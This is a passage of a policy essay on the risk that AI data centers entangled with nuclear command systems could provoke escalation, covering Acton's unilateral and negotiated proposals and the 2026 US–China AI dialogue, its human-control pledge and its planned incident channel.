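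Acton thinks steps a country can take alone are the most promising in the current political climate. He would start by teaching defense officials about entanglement. Officers are less likely to overreact to a strike on a dual-use system if they know the enemy may have had a conventional reason for it. Planners who know the enemy may misread an attack are more likely to look for another way to achieve the same thing. He suggests giving the job to one senior official, such as the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, who would also consider the risk when the military buys new command systems. That official could ask cloud companies about the risk too.

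Governments can also warn each other privately about sites they consider part of their nuclear forces. India and Pakistan have gone further by agreeing in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of these facilities every January since 1992, through several military crises, though neither country inspects the other's sites.

For AI, the lists would have to be short. If a government listed every large data center, its rival would probably doubt that all of them were connected to nuclear weapons and ignore the list. A short list of warning and command sites would be more believable, but it would also show the rival where to aim if it wanted to start a nuclear war. The rival already knows about the big radars and command bunkers, so a government could list those and quietly keep its less visible systems away from AI campuses.

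Acton also suggests agreements for when relations improve, including a norm against hacking nuclear command systems and a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude. The ban would protect the high orbits where the most important warning satellites are, and violations would be fairly easy to see. The norm against hacking would be much harder to define, and it would conflict with ordinary spying.

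### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first one under their trade consultation mechanism, during talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after Xi's state visit to Washington, they announced that the dialogue would continue in November and that they would set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

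Bessent leads the American side. On November 10 he said that one aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two governments to share methods for testing models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. The agreement didn't appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge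 of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Like Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, this promise concerns who makes the decision, not where the computing behind it is done, so it would do little to reduce entanglement.

The incident channel could be more useful, depending on who answers it. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads the Chinese side, are economic officials, and both governments were preparing the next round, due on November 27, through their trade talks, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. That is a sensible way to keep the dialogue going while relations over chips are bad. But a message about a strike or suspected sabotage would have to reach military commanders within minutes, and neither government has said publicly whether the channel connects to them or whether such events count as "incidents".

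The channel also couldn't do much to reassure the other side in the middle of an attack. A government that wanted only to slow its rival's AI would call to say so, but a government starting a nuclear war would have good reason to make the same call. Chinese leaders who got that call from Washington while missiles were landing would therefore learn almost nothing about American intentions.

A call could help more when the evidence is ambiguous and nothing has exploded. If American engineers found foreign code in a data center that served both a training run and an intelligence agency, officials could ask Beijing about it before the armed forces drew their own conclusions. Beijing might lie, but it might also have a reason to explain, especially if it had only been spying and realized that Washington was treating the code as preparation for war.

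The two governments could use the next rounds of talks to say in advance which systems they would consider part of their nuclear forces, and to declare that they don't run missile warning on AI campuses. Neither could verify the other's declaration, but each would have to find out whether its own was true. Officials would then already know whether a campus was running missile warning if a missile ever hit it.
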